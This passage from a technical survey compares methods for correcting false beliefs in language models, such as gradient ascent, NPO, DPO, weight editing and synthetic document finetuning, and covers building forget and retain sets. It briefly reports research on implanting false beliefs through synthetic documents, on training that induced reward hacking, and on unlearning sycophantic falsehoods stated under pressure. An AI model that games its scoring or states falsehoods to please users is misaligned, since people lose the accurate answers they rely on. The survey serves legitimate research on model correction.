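$$\Delta z_t = \eta\,(1-p_t), \qquad \Delta z_v = -\eta\, p_v \quad (v \neq t).$$

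The most probable rival loses the most. This is the reverse of gradient ascent, which gives the most probable rival the largest gain.

### One objective for both

Niwa and colleagues suppress and teach in the same update. For a question $x$, let $b_f$ be the false belief that leads to the wrong answer $y_f$, and $b_t$ the true belief that leads to the right answer $y_t$. Training maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\left[L(y_f, b_f \mid x)\right] \;-\; \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{reinforce}}\left[L(y_t, b_t \mid x)\right].$$

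The first term is gradient ascent on the forget set, and the second, weighted by $\lambda$, is ordinary training on the reinforce set. The researchers chose their settings by accuracy on held-out questions. They used $\lambda = 0.5$ and the same number of texts in each set, so a true text counts half as much as a false one. With these settings, all three models answered more new questions correctly.

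The effect of $\lambda$ is easiest to see when the false claim $f$ and the truth $t$ compete as answers to one prompt. Training then minimizes $\log p_f - \lambda \log p_t$, and a step changes the logits by

$$\Delta z_f = -\eta\,[1-(1-\lambda)p_f], \qquad \Delta z_t = \eta\,[\lambda + (1-\lambda)p_t], \qquad \Delta z_v = \eta\,(1-\lambda)\,p_v,$$

where $v$ is any other answer, such as a paraphrase of the false claim. At $\lambda = 0$, the paraphrase receives the full push of the squeezing effect. At 0.5 it receives half of that, and at 1 it receives none. The table continues the earlier invented example, again with a step size of 2.

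| Probabilities after three steps | False claim | Paraphrase | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Suppress only ($\lambda = 0$) | 0.01 | 0.93 | 0.06 |
| Joint, $\lambda = 0.1$ | 0.01 | 0.84 | 0.15 |
| Joint, $\lambda = 0.5$ | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.91 |
| Joint, $\lambda = 1$ | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| Teach only | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.89 |

The total force differs between rows, so the pattern matters more than the exact values. A $\lambda$ of 0.1 is clearly too low, since the model ends up producing a paraphrase of the false belief. At 0.5 the truth ends up ahead, although after one step the paraphrase is at 0.35 and the truth at 0.34.

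In the last row, teaching alone does almost as well as the joint objective, and it leaves the paraphrase slightly weaker than $\lambda = 0.5$ does. This example therefore gives little reason to accept the risks of adding suppression to teaching, though there may be reasons it leaves out.

One possible explanation is that a false belief affects many prompts where the true sentence doesn't directly compete with it. Training on "Swallows are birds" lowers the probability of "fish" after "Swallows are", but it may do little when someone asks for a list of fish that migrate to Africa. If $\lambda$ is too high, the objective behaves almost like teaching alone, so the false belief may survive on prompts like this one. A high $\lambda$ also gives more weight to any false statements included by mistake in the reinforce set, and the model may start to repeat the few sentences it has trained on most.

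The example also leaves out that the balance between suppression and teaching changes during training. The true and false sentences usually diverge after a few words, and from then on their tokens no longer compete directly. The push against a false token is proportional to $1-p_f$, and the push towards a true one to $\lambda(1-p_t)$. With $\lambda = 0.5$ and the starting probabilities in the table, these are 0.30 and 0.46, so teaching is stronger. Once the false token has fallen to 0.01 and the true one has risen to 0.90, they are 0.99 and 0.05, so suppression is about twenty times as strong even though the false token is already very unlikely. No fixed $\lambda$ prevents this. A developer could stop early, or replace the gradient ascent term with the bounded NPO loss.

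There is a further oddity in what the objective suppresses. The loss on a belief and its answer splits into two parts:

$$L(y_f, b_f \mid x) = -\log p(b_f \mid x) - \log p(y_f \mid x, b_f).$$

Raising the first part of the suppression term makes the false belief less probable, and raising the second makes the wrong answer less probable *given* that belief. But if swallows were fish, it would be reasonable to conclude that they have gills. Raising the second part therefore penalizes a sound inference from a false premise, which doesn't need correcting. The effect is probably small at first, because the search selects beliefs that make the answer likely, and training only weakly lowers the probability of tokens that are already likely. Still, a developer who wants to change only the belief should leave the answer out of the suppression term.

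### Training on pairs of true and false statements

Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method from which Zhang and colleagues derived NPO, offers another way to combine the two aims. Developers normally use it to train a model on pairs of responses in which people preferred one to the other. Here the preferred response is the true statement $t$ and the rejected one is the false statement $f$. The loss for a pair is

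$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma(\beta m), \qquad m = \log\frac{p_\theta(t)}{p_{\theta_0}(t)} - \log\frac{p_\theta(f)}{p_{\theta_0}(f)},$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ and $\theta_0$ is the starting model.

This loss has two advantages over the joint objective. First, it cannot fall below zero, and its gradients for both statements shrink together as the gap $m$ widens, so suppression doesn't dominate late in training. Second, when the statements share their opening words, the loss acts only on the words that differ. The probability of "Swallows are" appears in both terms of $m$ and cancels, leaving only "birds" and "fish".

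The weakness is that $m$ measures only a difference. It grows when the truth becomes more probable, but it also grows when both statements become less probable and the false one falls faster. For example, $m$ grows if training halves the probability of the truth and cuts that of the false claim to a hundredth of its earlier value.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| False claim | 0.70 | 0.007 |
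| Everything else | 0.22 | 0.953 |
| DPO loss | 0.693 | 0.517 |
| DPO loss plus ordinary loss on the truth | 3.219 | 3.736 |

The two log ratios are $-0.69$ and $-4.61$, so $m = 3.91$ and the loss is $\log(1+e^{-0.391}) \approx 0.517$. Training has worked by this measure, but the model now gives neither the true answer nor the false one about 95 percent of the time.

This could not happen if the true and false claims had separate logits, because each step would raise the true claim's logit and lower the false claim's. But in a real network, both claims depend on the same weights. An account of how swallows breathe through lungs shares most of its words with an account of how they breathe through gills, so an update that makes one much less likely can also make the other less likely.

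The simplest remedy, shown in the last row of the table, is to add the ordinary training loss on the true statement. The combined loss rises in this example, so training would no longer favour the change. Any weight above about 0.25 on the added term is enough here. A milder version applies a penalty only when the probability of the truth falls below its starting value, but this would let it stay at 0.08, which doesn't help if the model was wrong to begin with. It also helps to write short pairs of statements that differ only in the false word. With any of these remedies, the developer should log the two probabilities separately during training, because the developer can't detect the problem from the loss alone.

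### Training on substitute answers

Methods for removing private data leave a similar gap after suppression and fill it with invented answers. *Alternate Preference Optimization for Unlearning Factual Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2024) argues that NPO often leads to nonsense because it gives the model no guidance on what to say in place of the forgotten answer. Its method, AltPO, generates plausible alternatives to each forgotten answer and applies the DPO loss with the alternative as the preferred response. It also adds the ordinary loss on a retain set.

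AltPO uses several invented answers per question so that the model doesn't become certain of any one of them, since confidently repeating an invented answer would be misinformation. When the aim is to correct a false belief, there is one right answer, and the model should be fairly certain of it. Unchanged, AltPO would replace one falsehood about swallows with several. A developer could keep the design but use different wordings of the truth instead of invented answers.

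*ReLearn* drops suppression entirely and instead trains the model on vague answers to the questions it should no longer answer precisely. For example, if a user asks how fans can contact a certain person, the model should reply that they can use "conventional electronic communication channels", without giving the email address.

A second language model prepares the training data by rewriting each question in four ways: with different wording, with an added situation, with noise in the text, and with a different logical form, such as asking for the parts of an email address separately. It then writes a vague answer to each version, checks that the answer reveals nothing sensitive, and writes another if the check fails. The pipeline also mixes in general questions and splits some answers into sentences to complete, so that the model being trained doesn't learn the new answer only in question-and-answer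 form. Training uses the ordinary loss on all of this data and on a retain set, plus a Kullback–Leibler penalty on the retain set.

On a set of private facts, Llama-2-7b-chat trained with *ReLearn* forgot 88 percent of what it should and kept 74 percent of the rest. With NPO and an ordinary retain loss, it forgot 99 percent and kept 45 percent. GPT-4o rated the fluency of answers about the forgotten facts at 4.94 out of 5 for *ReLearn* and 1.12 for NPO. Part of that gap comes from the retain loss, since NPO with a Kullback–Leibler retain loss scored 4.65, though it kept only 35 percent of the other knowledge.

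To correct beliefs, the obvious change is to replace the vague answers with true ones. The question rewriting could be reused as is, and it addresses a weakness of training on a single sentence. The reported forgetting scores would be unsuitable because a fact counts as forgotten if the answer mentions few of the original details or contradicts them, so a vague reply and a true one score equally well.

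### Suppressing first and teaching second

Ni, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Forgetting before Learning*, argue that old knowledge interferes with new knowledge, and that a model should therefore lose the first before it trains on the second. Their method, F-Learning, uses weight subtraction to remove the old answers and then finetunes the model on the new ones:

$$\theta' = \theta - \lambda\left(\text{FT}(\theta, K_{\text{old}}) - \theta\right), \qquad \theta^* = \text{FT}(\theta', K_{\text{new}}),$$

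where $\text{FT}$ stands for finetuning and $K_{\text{old}}$ and $K_{\text{new}}$ are the old and new answers. In this formula $\lambda$ sets how much to forget. The second stage is ordinary finetuning, so the last thing the model trains on is the new answer, and the late takeover by suppression can't occur.

They tested this on two standard sets of edits, zsRE and CounterFact. In one edit, the model had to answer New Orleans instead of Los Angeles when asked where the musician Marl Young lived when he died. The table gives percentage accuracy on the new answers. The last column shows the results when LoRA is used for the subtraction stage.

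| Model and data | Finetuning alone | Subtract first | Subtract first with LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, zsRE | 81.0 | 84.7 | 82.4 |
| Llama 2 7B, CounterFact | 66.0 | 69.5 | 78.7 |
| LLaMA 7B, zsRE | 70.5 | 83.1 | 75.2 |
| LLaMA 7B, CounterFact | 32.1 | 56.4 | 32.4 |
| BLOOM 7B, zsRE | 44.6 | 44.8 | 44.7 |

Subtracting first helped in every row, but the gain ranged from 0.1 to 24 percentage points. Neither full subtraction nor subtraction with LoRA was consistently better. With LLaMA 7B on CounterFact, subtraction with LoRA left accuracy on the new answers unchanged and lowered it on reworded questions from 32.0 to 26.9 percent. Ni and colleagues report that they tried LoRA because full subtraction sometimes destroyed the model's basic abilities.

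The set-up favours the two-stage method. Before each experiment, Ni and colleagues trained the model on the old answers for three passes to give it something to forget, then subtracted a change that came from training on those same answers. Real models pick up false beliefs during their original training, mixed with everything else, so a developer has no equally clean change to subtract. Ni and colleagues warn that the subtraction can do damage if the model never learned the old answers. The method also involves more training in total than finetuning alone, and a fair comparison would give both the same amount. I would not read these results as showing that suppression should generally come first, least of all in current models, which are very different from the ones in the table.

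### Replacing one answer directly in the weights

Direct weight editing needs no gradient training on documents. The developer names a subject, its old answer and its new one, and a calculation gives the new weights. ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit all work this way. Like the unlearning method LAW, they treat a weight matrix $W$ as a memory that returns the value $Wk$ for a key $k$. LAW disturbs that value, whereas an editing method searches for a value $v$ that makes the model produce the new answer and stores it under the same key. The simplest change that does this is

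$$W' = W + \frac{(v - Wk)\,k^\top}{k^\top k}.$$

Multiplying both sides by $k$ gives $W'k = v$, so the new value replaces the old one. For any other key $q$, the output changes by $k^\top q / k^\top k$ times the change in the output for $k$. If all keys have length 1, a reworded question whose key overlaps with $k$ by 0.8 receives 80 percent of the change, and a question with no overlap receives none. But a question about penguins whose key overlaps by 0.5 would receive half of a correction meant for swallows.

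The three methods differ mainly in how they limit this spillover. ROME adjusts the formula using keys from ordinary text, so that directions common in such text change less. MEMIT edits thousands of facts at once and spreads the change over several layers. AlphaEdit removes the part of the change that would affect a sample of keys the developer wants to preserve, which is similar to QR-Erase.

In Ni and colleagues' tests on Llama 2, MEMIT reached 83.6 percent on zsRE, close to their own method, but only 61.9 percent on CounterFact. ROME had almost no effect, with accuracy on the new zsRE answers at 43.7 percent both before and after. Ni and colleagues suggest that ROME can't alter enough weights, and that the heavy training on old answers interfered with how it locates facts.

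This format suits a belief like "Swallows are fish", which has one subject and one wrong answer, better than it suits an explanation. To give AlphaEdit a complex claim, Slocum and colleagues had to break a description several paragraphs long into sentences and have another model rewrite each one as a subject with an old and a new answer. The edited model often learned one consequence of the claim without forming a coherent belief.

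### Teaching through synthetic documents

Synthetic document finetuning (SDF) takes the opposite approach and surrounds the model with text in which the claim is simply part of the world. The version that Slocum and colleagues used has these steps:

1. The developer writes a "universe context", a description of several paragraphs in which the claim is true, with background, supporting reasons and consequences.
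2. A language model lists types of document that could mention the claim, such as news articles, academic papers and textbooks.
3. For each type, it proposes ideas for specific documents.
4. It writes the documents, then criticizes and revises them.
5. The developer puts a fixed marker at the start of each document and leaves the marker out of the loss.
6. The developer adds an equal number of ordinary web pages and finetunes the model on everything, with the same next-word loss as in its original training.

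Without the marker and the web pages, the model tended to bring up the new claim in answers to unrelated questions. In the main experiments, Slocum and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter model on 40,000 synthetic documents and 40,000 web pages for each claim. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) used 10,000 documents per claim and trained on them once. It also tested a version with only 200 to 500 documents per claim, in which the model learns to believe whatever facts a developer lists in the prompt. Corrections would then take much less work, but the model gave up these beliefs more easily when someone argued with it over several turns.

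For swallows, the universe context would say that they are birds with lungs and feathers. It could also explain why people compare their flight to swimming, since that comparison might have led the model to the error, and a correction alone would not address it.

We can only infer whether SDF works for this purpose, because researchers have mostly used it to implant falsehoods. Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 true facts, but as a control in a study of internal representations, not to correct an error. They found that plausible claims take hold better than claims that contradict basic knowledge of the world. This should favour the truth, which usually fits the rest of what a model has learned. The advantage may be smaller when the model has built other beliefs around the false one, because the truth would then conflict with them. SDF also has no term that suppresses the old belief, which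 could remain as a strong second choice. *Targeted Insertion, Untargeted Reversal*, a course project by Le-Cascarino, has a suitable design for testing this: implant a belief with SDF, train the model again to reverse it, and measure the belief in both phases.

### Training on denials

A possible shortcut is to train the model on documents that contain the false claim and are labelled as false. Penman (2026) tested this in *Epistemic Goggles* on Qwen3-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model. One set of about 10,000 synthetic documents claimed that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics. In the labelled version, strongly worded notices before and after each document said that nothing in it had happened. The table gives the percentage of answers in which the model identified the claim as fictional.

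| Claim or set of claims | Documents without labels | Documents labelled false | Documents without labels, edited gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheeran | 22 | 22 | 94 |
| Dentist | 30 | 0 | 76 |
| Novelists | 1 | 1 | 89 |
| Mixed | 7 | 12 | 94 |

The labels made no consistent difference. On average, the model recognized the claim as fictional in about 9 percent of answers after training on labelled documents and in 15 percent after training on unlabelled ones. These results show that denying the claim failed to stop it from spreading, but not that labels make matters worse, because the estimates for the dentist claim are very uncertain.

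The same kind of model has no trouble with such a notice when the notice and the document are both in its prompt. Penman suggests that the relative lengths of the two may explain the difference. Next-word training counts every token, so if a 50-word notice introduces a 500-word story, about nine tenths of the training makes the story more probable.

The last column shows Penman's remedy, a separate network that modifies the gradients during finetuning. He trained it so that a model finetuned on a document answers like a copy that was told in its prompt that the document was fiction. Training the network takes about 190 hours of processor time on high-end chips for each model and each kind of label, but it then works on new documents. Penman tested the method on claims the model had just encountered, so the results don't show whether it can remove a belief the model already held.

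Raza, Qureshi and colleagues (2025), in *Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models*, report that training on labelled falsehoods does help. They mixed 1,611 fact-checked false claims, each paired with a correction, into about 30,600 true question-and-answer pairs. On average, the four small models they tested rejected 76 percent of new false claims after training, up from 46 percent. Accuracy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, rose from 40 to 52 percent. When the false claims used in training were all about health, the model rejected 84 percent of new false claims about health and 65 percent of those about politics and science.

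The two findings are compatible because the models were trained to produce different outputs. Penman's model was trained to produce the false story, while Raza and colleagues trained theirs to reject or correct short false claims. All 200 claims in their rejection test were false, however, so a model that rejected everything would score 100 percent. The gain on TruthfulQA makes it unlikely that the models did this, but part of the improvement may come from a general tendency to contradict claims. A test with equal numbers of true and false claims would distinguish that tendency from an ability to recognise false claims.

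The wording of a denial might also matter. In an informal experiment, the forum user gabeorosan found that a model mostly ignored a flat statement that a document was false, but believed the document's claim less when a credible expert denied it. A reader pointed out that the model might simply have learned to disbelieve that one claim, and gabeorosan agreed that differences in phrasing explained much of the result. Models can also learn from text that discusses something without asserting or demonstrating it. In preliminary work, Hu, Wright and colleagues (*Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*) trained models on documents that only discussed whether the model Claude exploits flaws in how its work is scored. The trained models exploited such flaws more or less often, depending on the documents.

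A developer should state the truth directly, as in "Swallows are birds", and avoid sentences such as "It is a myth that swallows are fish", which train the model to write the false claim. If the correction has to mention the claim, the developer can put the claim in the prompt and compute the loss only on the reply that corrects it.

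## Choosing the text to train on

To correct OLMo's claim that the gyrfalcon has the best camouflage in the Sahara, a developer could suppress the answer "gyrfalcon", the training text that contributed most to that answer, or the belief that gyrfalcons live in the Middle East and blend into sandy ground. Niwa and colleagues trained models on each kind of target with the same joint objective, so their comparison is the most direct available.

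### Answers, documents and beliefs

Suppressing the wrong answer takes the least work, because the answer key supplies all the text. Training makes "gyrfalcon" less probable after this question and "a horned viper" more probable. But the model could learn to avoid one word after one question and still say in every other context that gyrfalcons live in the desert.

Suppressing training documents makes most sense when a document states the falsehood, as the altered passages in RESTOR did. Niwa and colleagues instead suppressed true texts, such as the sentence about scarce food in deserts. They chose these texts with an attribution method that unlearns the model's answer and then checks which training texts have become less probable, and they searched only correct evidence. Their experiment therefore shows what happens when a developer suppresses true statements that a model may have misapplied,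 but not whether removing false documents works.

For the belief target, the texts are the sentences that Forward-Backward Beam Search found, each followed by the answer it supports.

### The experiment

The three models were OLMo (7 billion weights), Pythia (6.9 billion) and RedPajama (7 billion), all tuned to follow instructions. The questions came from HotpotQA, which has free-form answers, and from SciQ and OpenBookQA, which contain multiple-choice science questions.

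Niwa and colleagues used a question for training only if its text and answer both appeared in full in the model's pretraining corpus. They divided the remaining questions equally between a development set, for choosing settings, and an evaluation set. This gave about 70,000 training questions and 4,000 evaluation questions for HotpotQA, 9,000 and 2,000 for SciQ, and 3,000 and 1,000 for OpenBookQA.

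They first ran each untouched model on the training questions, then applied their method to the questions it got wrong. Afterwards, the models answered all the questions again without writing out any beliefs.

For the 4,830 HotpotQA training questions that OLMo originally got wrong and the 65,170 it got right, the reported percentages give these approximate counts:

| Target | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers lost | Accuracy after training |
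|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | 4,470 | 3,980 | 93.8% |
| Documents | 3,910 | 6,780 | 89.0% |
| Beliefs | 4,180 | 2,540 | 95.4% |

Training on beliefs raised accuracy from 93.1 to 95.4 percent. It corrected 87 percent of the original errors, but the number of errors fell by only about a third, from 4,830 to 3,190. Roughly four fifths of the remaining errors were on questions the model had answered correctly before training.

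Training on answers corrected more errors than training on beliefs did, but it also made more right answers wrong. Training on documents left the model worse than it was at the start.

### Results on new questions

Accuracy on the training questions is weak evidence of what the model believes, because the training texts contained the correct answers. The new evaluation questions are a better test. In each cell below, the first number is the percent accuracy on the training questions and the second is the percent accuracy on the evaluation questions.

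| Dataset and model | Untouched | Answers | Documents | Beliefs | Gain from beliefs on new questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, OLMo | 93.1 / 42.9 | 93.8 / 39.6 | 89.0 / 42.9 | 95.4 / 46.2 | 3.3 |
| HotpotQA, Pythia | 86.9 / 34.3 | 88.9 / 31.4 | 85.3 / 33.5 | 90.5 / 38.5 | 4.2 |
| HotpotQA, RedPajama | 87.1 / 36.5 | 85.4 / 34.1 | 84.3 / 35.6 | 89.2 / 38.5 | 2.0 |
| SciQ, OLMo | 94.5 / 68.9 | 91.0 / 62.0 | 90.0 / 65.0 | 95.2 / 71.4 | 2.5 |
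| SciQ, Pythia | 91.8 / 57.3 | 91.7 / 55.0 | 89.7 / 57.0 | 93.2 / 60.2 | 2.9 |
| SciQ, RedPajama | 89.6 / 48.6 | 90.7 / 44.2 | 86.4 / 47.8 | 91.1 / 52.6 | 4.0 |
| OpenBookQA, OLMo | 92.0 / 71.7 | 90.3 / 65.8 | 90.6 / 69.6 | 94.6 / 75.4 | 3.7 |
| OpenBookQA, Pythia | 90.6 / 63.5 | 87.7 / 59.3 | 91.1 / 63.8 | 91.8 / 66.0 | 2.5 |
| OpenBookQA, RedPajama | 91.2 / 64.5 | 86.3 / 61.7 | 88.2 / 64.0 | 94.3 / 68.2 | 3.7 |

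The paper reports that training on beliefs gives gains of "up to 9.6 points" on new questions, but this is relative to training on answers. The figure comes from OLMo on OpenBookQA, where accuracy was 75.4% after training on beliefs and 65.8% after training on answers. Training on answers is a weak baseline because it lowered accuracy on new questions in all nine rows of the table. Compared with the untouched model, training on beliefs raised accuracy by 2.0 to 4.2 points. For OLMo on HotpotQA, this amounts to about 130 more right answers out of 4,000.

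The gains are small but consistent. Training on beliefs also did better on new questions than all five attribution methods Niwa and colleagues tried, in every comparison. They tested for statistical significance by resampling, but they give one result per model and dataset, so it isn't clear how much the gains would vary if they repeated the training.

The untouched models' two numbers differ so much partly because of how Niwa and colleagues selected the questions. OLMo answered 93.1 percent of the HotpotQA questions whose text was in its corpus and 42.9 percent of the others. The false beliefs therefore came from occasional errors on familiar material, while the evaluation used less familiar material. Improvement under those conditions is encouraging, but nobody checked which new questions depended on a corrected belief, so the gain could have another cause.

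### What produced the gain

One possible cause is practice at explaining. The belief texts are longer than the answer texts and include a reason for each answer, and Niwa and colleagues cite earlier evidence that explanations help models learn. A fair control would be to train a model on true sentences of the same length that are unrelated to its errors.

It is also unclear whether suppression contributed anything. Niwa and colleagues report no run that only suppressed false beliefs or only reinforced true ones. They tried three weights for the loss term that reinforces true beliefs (0.1, 0.5 and 1) but give results only for 0.5. Training on true beliefs alone might have produced the whole gain, or a larger one.

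*Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (Tang and Khanna, 2026) studied two 32-billion-parameter models that answered questions correctly in a neutral setting but stated falsehoods under pressure, for example when told to agree with the user. Suppressing the false answers with NPO left much of this behaviour in place. Training the models to give their own truthful answers under pressure removed almost all of it, with no suppression term. This is only indirect evidence about correcting false beliefs, because these models already knew the truth, which a model with a false belief may not.

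The original study appeared in the *Findings of ACL* in July 2025, and no independent replication seems to have followed by October 2026. Its models were old and small even at the time, and no person judged whether the beliefs were plausible. The results are a reasonable argument for including an explanation in the training text, but much weaker evidence that suppressing false beliefs improves reasoning.

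### Building the forget set

A developer normally starts with an unwanted output and has to work out which texts to suppress and which to protect. *Randomized Antipodal Search Done Right for Data Pareto Improvement of LLM Unlearning* (2026) calls this choice the real bottleneck in practical unlearning.

The forget set should contain only claims that the model actually makes. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Confess What You Know*, tested the effect of including others. For each of 20 invented authors in the TOFU benchmark, they divided 15 facts into three groups of five. The model had learned the first two groups but not the third. They then ran 60 steps of gradient ascent on either the first group alone or the first and third together. The table gives the average probability of the correct answers.

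| Facts | Before | Forget set: first group | Forget set: first and third groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| First group, learned and targeted | 0.995 | 0.312 | 0.292 |
| Second group, learned but not targeted | 0.996 | 0.624 | 0.382 |
| Other authors | 0.995 | 0.658 | 0.412 |

Adding facts that the model had never learned to the unlearning set barely improved forgetting and did much more damage to the model's knowledge of other authors. The researchers explain that the gradient for an unknown fact has no specific memory to act on, so it overlaps broadly with the gradients for everything else. Forgetting some facts about an author also didn't spread to the other facts about that author. The model lost about as much of its knowledge of those other facts as it did of facts about other authors, so the loss came from general damage.

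The search that Niwa and colleagues used to find beliefs to suppress can return a sentence that the model doesn't believe. Including such sentences in a forget set may do more harm than good.

Kim and colleagues propose a way to avoid this. They ask the model to state what it knows about a subject, split its statements into single claims, ask follow-up questions about details, and turn the results into questions and answers. They then sample several answers to each question and discard the claim if the answers contradict it too often. This check measures consistency, not truth, so a false claim passes if the model repeats it consistently. That makes the method suitable for finding false beliefs, although the developer still has to separate the false claims from the true ones.

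The researchers estimate that 54 percent of the resulting forget set still concerned things the model had never learned, compared with 91 percent when a language model listed facts from memory. One step of gradient ascent on the new forget set raised the loss on other authors by 0.11, compared with 3.53 for the list made from memory.

Tang and Khanna filter more strictly. They ask each question with and without the pressure, and keep it only if the model gives the true answer in one case and the false answer in the other. For sycophancy, 17.6 percent of 7,268 candidates passed for one model and 36.5 percent for the other, so a forget set built for one model may not suit another. A developer could use the same comparison to find out whether a model hasn't learned the true answer or has learned it but fails to use it.

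### Covering different forms of the question

Because forgetting one fact doesn't remove related facts, the forget set has to cover a false belief in several forms. In *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) built a dataset for this problem called SUITE. They list 25 facts for each topic and write three kinds of question about each fact. For the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, a direct question is how many seconds after liftoff it broke apart. A reverse question is which shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff. An indirect question, which doesn't name the shuttle, is how long the flight that ended in the January 1986 disaster lasted.

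Training uses the direct and reverse questions, each in 15 variants. The indirect questions appear only in the evaluation. A different language model writes the evaluation variants so that the trained model can't succeed by recognizing a style.

Peleg and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter Llama model on SUITE and, for comparison, on an older dataset. They counted a fact as remembered if any form of the question revealed it.

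| Method | Facts still remembered: older data | Facts still remembered: SUITE | Other knowledge: older data | Other knowledge: SUITE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched model | 100% | 100% | 51.1% | 51.1% |
| Gradient difference | 16% | 4% | 23.8% | 45.2% |
| NPO | 96% | 12% | 40.8% | 39.8% |
| RMU | 100% | 100% | 46.9% | 49.8% |

With the older data, NPO appeared to work when tested with direct questions, which revealed only 16 percent of the facts, but reverse questions revealed 92 percent. Training on SUITE closed most of this gap, but it changed the forget and retain sets at the same time, so the table doesn't show which change mattered more. The evaluation also favours SUITE because it follows the same design as the training data.

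For the belief that swallows are fish, a direct prompt would be "Swallows are", and a reverse prompt would be "One fish that nests in barns is the". "How does a swallow breathe?" is an indirect question, because the answer depends on what kind of animal a swallow is. The sentences should also vary in structure. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking Benign Relearning* that a model's suppressed knowledge returned more readily after training on questions about other people with the same structure as the forgotten ones than after training on other questions about the same people. Rewriting the forget set in varied structures before unlearning reduced this problem and made forgetting faster.

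A developer could go further and suppress the facts from which a model can deduce the target. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) tested this on a 27-billion-parameter model, using 236 forget examples both with and without supporting facts. For all five methods, including supporting facts improved forgetting but reduced the accuracy of nearby knowledge. With NPO and a retain loss, the forgetting score rose from 0.72 to 0.88, while the score for nearby knowledge fell from 0.92 to 0.89. This approach is riskier for false beliefs because the supporting facts may be true, such as "Fish have gills".

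### Covering different languages

A false belief can also survive in a language that the forget set leaves out. Lu and Koehn (2024), in *Learn and Unlearn in Multilingual LLMs Safety*, added false details to 100 news stories, such as a claim that AI-made artworks at the Museum of Modern Art contained hidden messages designed to influence visitors. They trained nine copies of Llama 3 8B, each on 10,000 true articles in English and 2,000 false ones. The false articles were in a different language for each copy: English, German, French, Chinese, Russian, Javanese, Urdu, Hausa or Armenian.

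The models then answered 100 questions in each language about the false details. When the questions were in the same language as the false articles, at least 60 answers repeated the false information. When the articles and questions were in two different widely used languages, such as German and French, the number was often above 40. False information from Hausa articles spread less to other languages, with 82 answers repeating it in Hausa but at most 11 in any other language.

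Next, Lu and Koehn applied gradient ascent to newly written versions of the false stories and trained the model normally on true ones. When the original falsehoods were in English, an English forget set removed 94 percent of false answers across all languages. When they were in another language, the result depended heavily on the language of the forget set. The table gives the change in the number of false answers.

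| Language of the forget set | Questions in English | Questions in other widely used languages | Questions in less widely used languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | −90% | −63% | Smaller falls, some increases |
| Source language of the falsehood | +11% | Little change | −84% |
| Twenty unrelated languages | +30% | +25% | +117% |
| Half English, half source language | Nearly all removed | Nearly all removed | Nearly all removed |

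An English forget set also failed in the source language, where it removed about 55 percent of false answers early in training and then made no further progress. A developer who tested only in English would have missed this. Adding languages doesn't help by itself, since the twenty-language forget set reduced false answers in the languages it included but increased them in others.

Training on both English and the source language also did the least damage. Accuracy in English on translated mathematics and science questions stayed at 92 percent with both languages, but fell to 67 percent with the source language alone.

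A developer often won't know the source language. Lu and Koehn suggest using perplexity to find it. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, and it is low when a model predicts the text well. They took false answers from a model trained on Armenian articles and translated them into all nine languages. The Armenian version had a perplexity of 1.3 under that model, compared with 6.9 under a standard Llama 3 model. The difference was smaller for the English version, at 9.2 compared with 10.9.

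These falsehoods entered the models through a single language shortly before unlearning. A misconception from pretraining may have come from several languages at once, so unlearning it in English and one other language might not be enough. How well forgetting carries over to other languages also depends on the method. When Lizzo and Heck unlearned invented authors in English only, the layer-limited version of QR-Erase also met the benchmark's standard for forgetting in Spanish, Italian and Hindi. NPO missed the standard in all four languages, by a much wider margin outside English.

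### Building the reinforce and retain sets

The reinforce set should use the same question forms and languages as the forget set, so that the model has a true answer wherever training removes a false one. It should also state consequences of the truth, such as "Swallows breathe with lungs".

The retain set protects the model's other knowledge, which is too much to list in full. Qiu and colleagues split it into a neighbour set, close in meaning to the forget set, and a world set of general knowledge. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) also combines related examples with Wikipedia text when the full retain set is unavailable.

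Neighbours can be close in several ways. *Standard vs. Modular Sampling* (2025) uses the example of unlearning Benedetto Varchi, a historian of the Italian Renaissance. Direct neighbours are people and things closely connected to him, and indirect neighbours are comparable figures, such as Leonardo Bruni. Syntactic neighbours are unrelated questions with the same form. Suppressing the answer to "When was Benedetto Varchi born?" can damage the answer to "When was Donald Trump born?" SUITE adds questions that share a word with the forget set. After training on the older dataset, where "Challenger" occurred only in the forget set, most of the tested models could no longer identify the first repeated letter in that word.

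For the swallow belief, the three sets could begin like this:

| Set | Kind of text | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Forget | Direct claim, with the loss on the last word only | "Swallows are fish" |
| Forget | Reverse claim, with the loss on the last word only | "One fish that nests in barns is the swallow" |
| Reinforce | Direct truth | "Swallows are birds" |
| Reinforce | Consequence | "Swallows breathe with lungs" |
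| Retain | Other facts about swallows | "Swallows catch insects in flight" |
| Retain | Related animals | "Penguins are birds" |
| Retain | Same form and same final word | "Trout are fish" |
| Retain | Same word in another sense | "To swallow food is to pass it down the throat" |
| Retain | General text | Encyclopedia articles on other subjects |

Choosing good neighbours probably deserves more effort than collecting a lot of general text. When *From Anchors to Supervision* (2026) replaced neighbours with Wikipedia text, scores on neighbouring knowledge fell slightly, from 0.58 to 0.56 with one retain penalty and from 0.62 to 0.60 with the other. *RA$^2$* (2026) cut its general text from 500 distinct passages to 25, repeating them to keep the total amount of training the same. Accuracy on a broad exam was 56.6 percent with 500 passages and 56.0 percent with 25, although it dipped to 52.9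 percent with 250.

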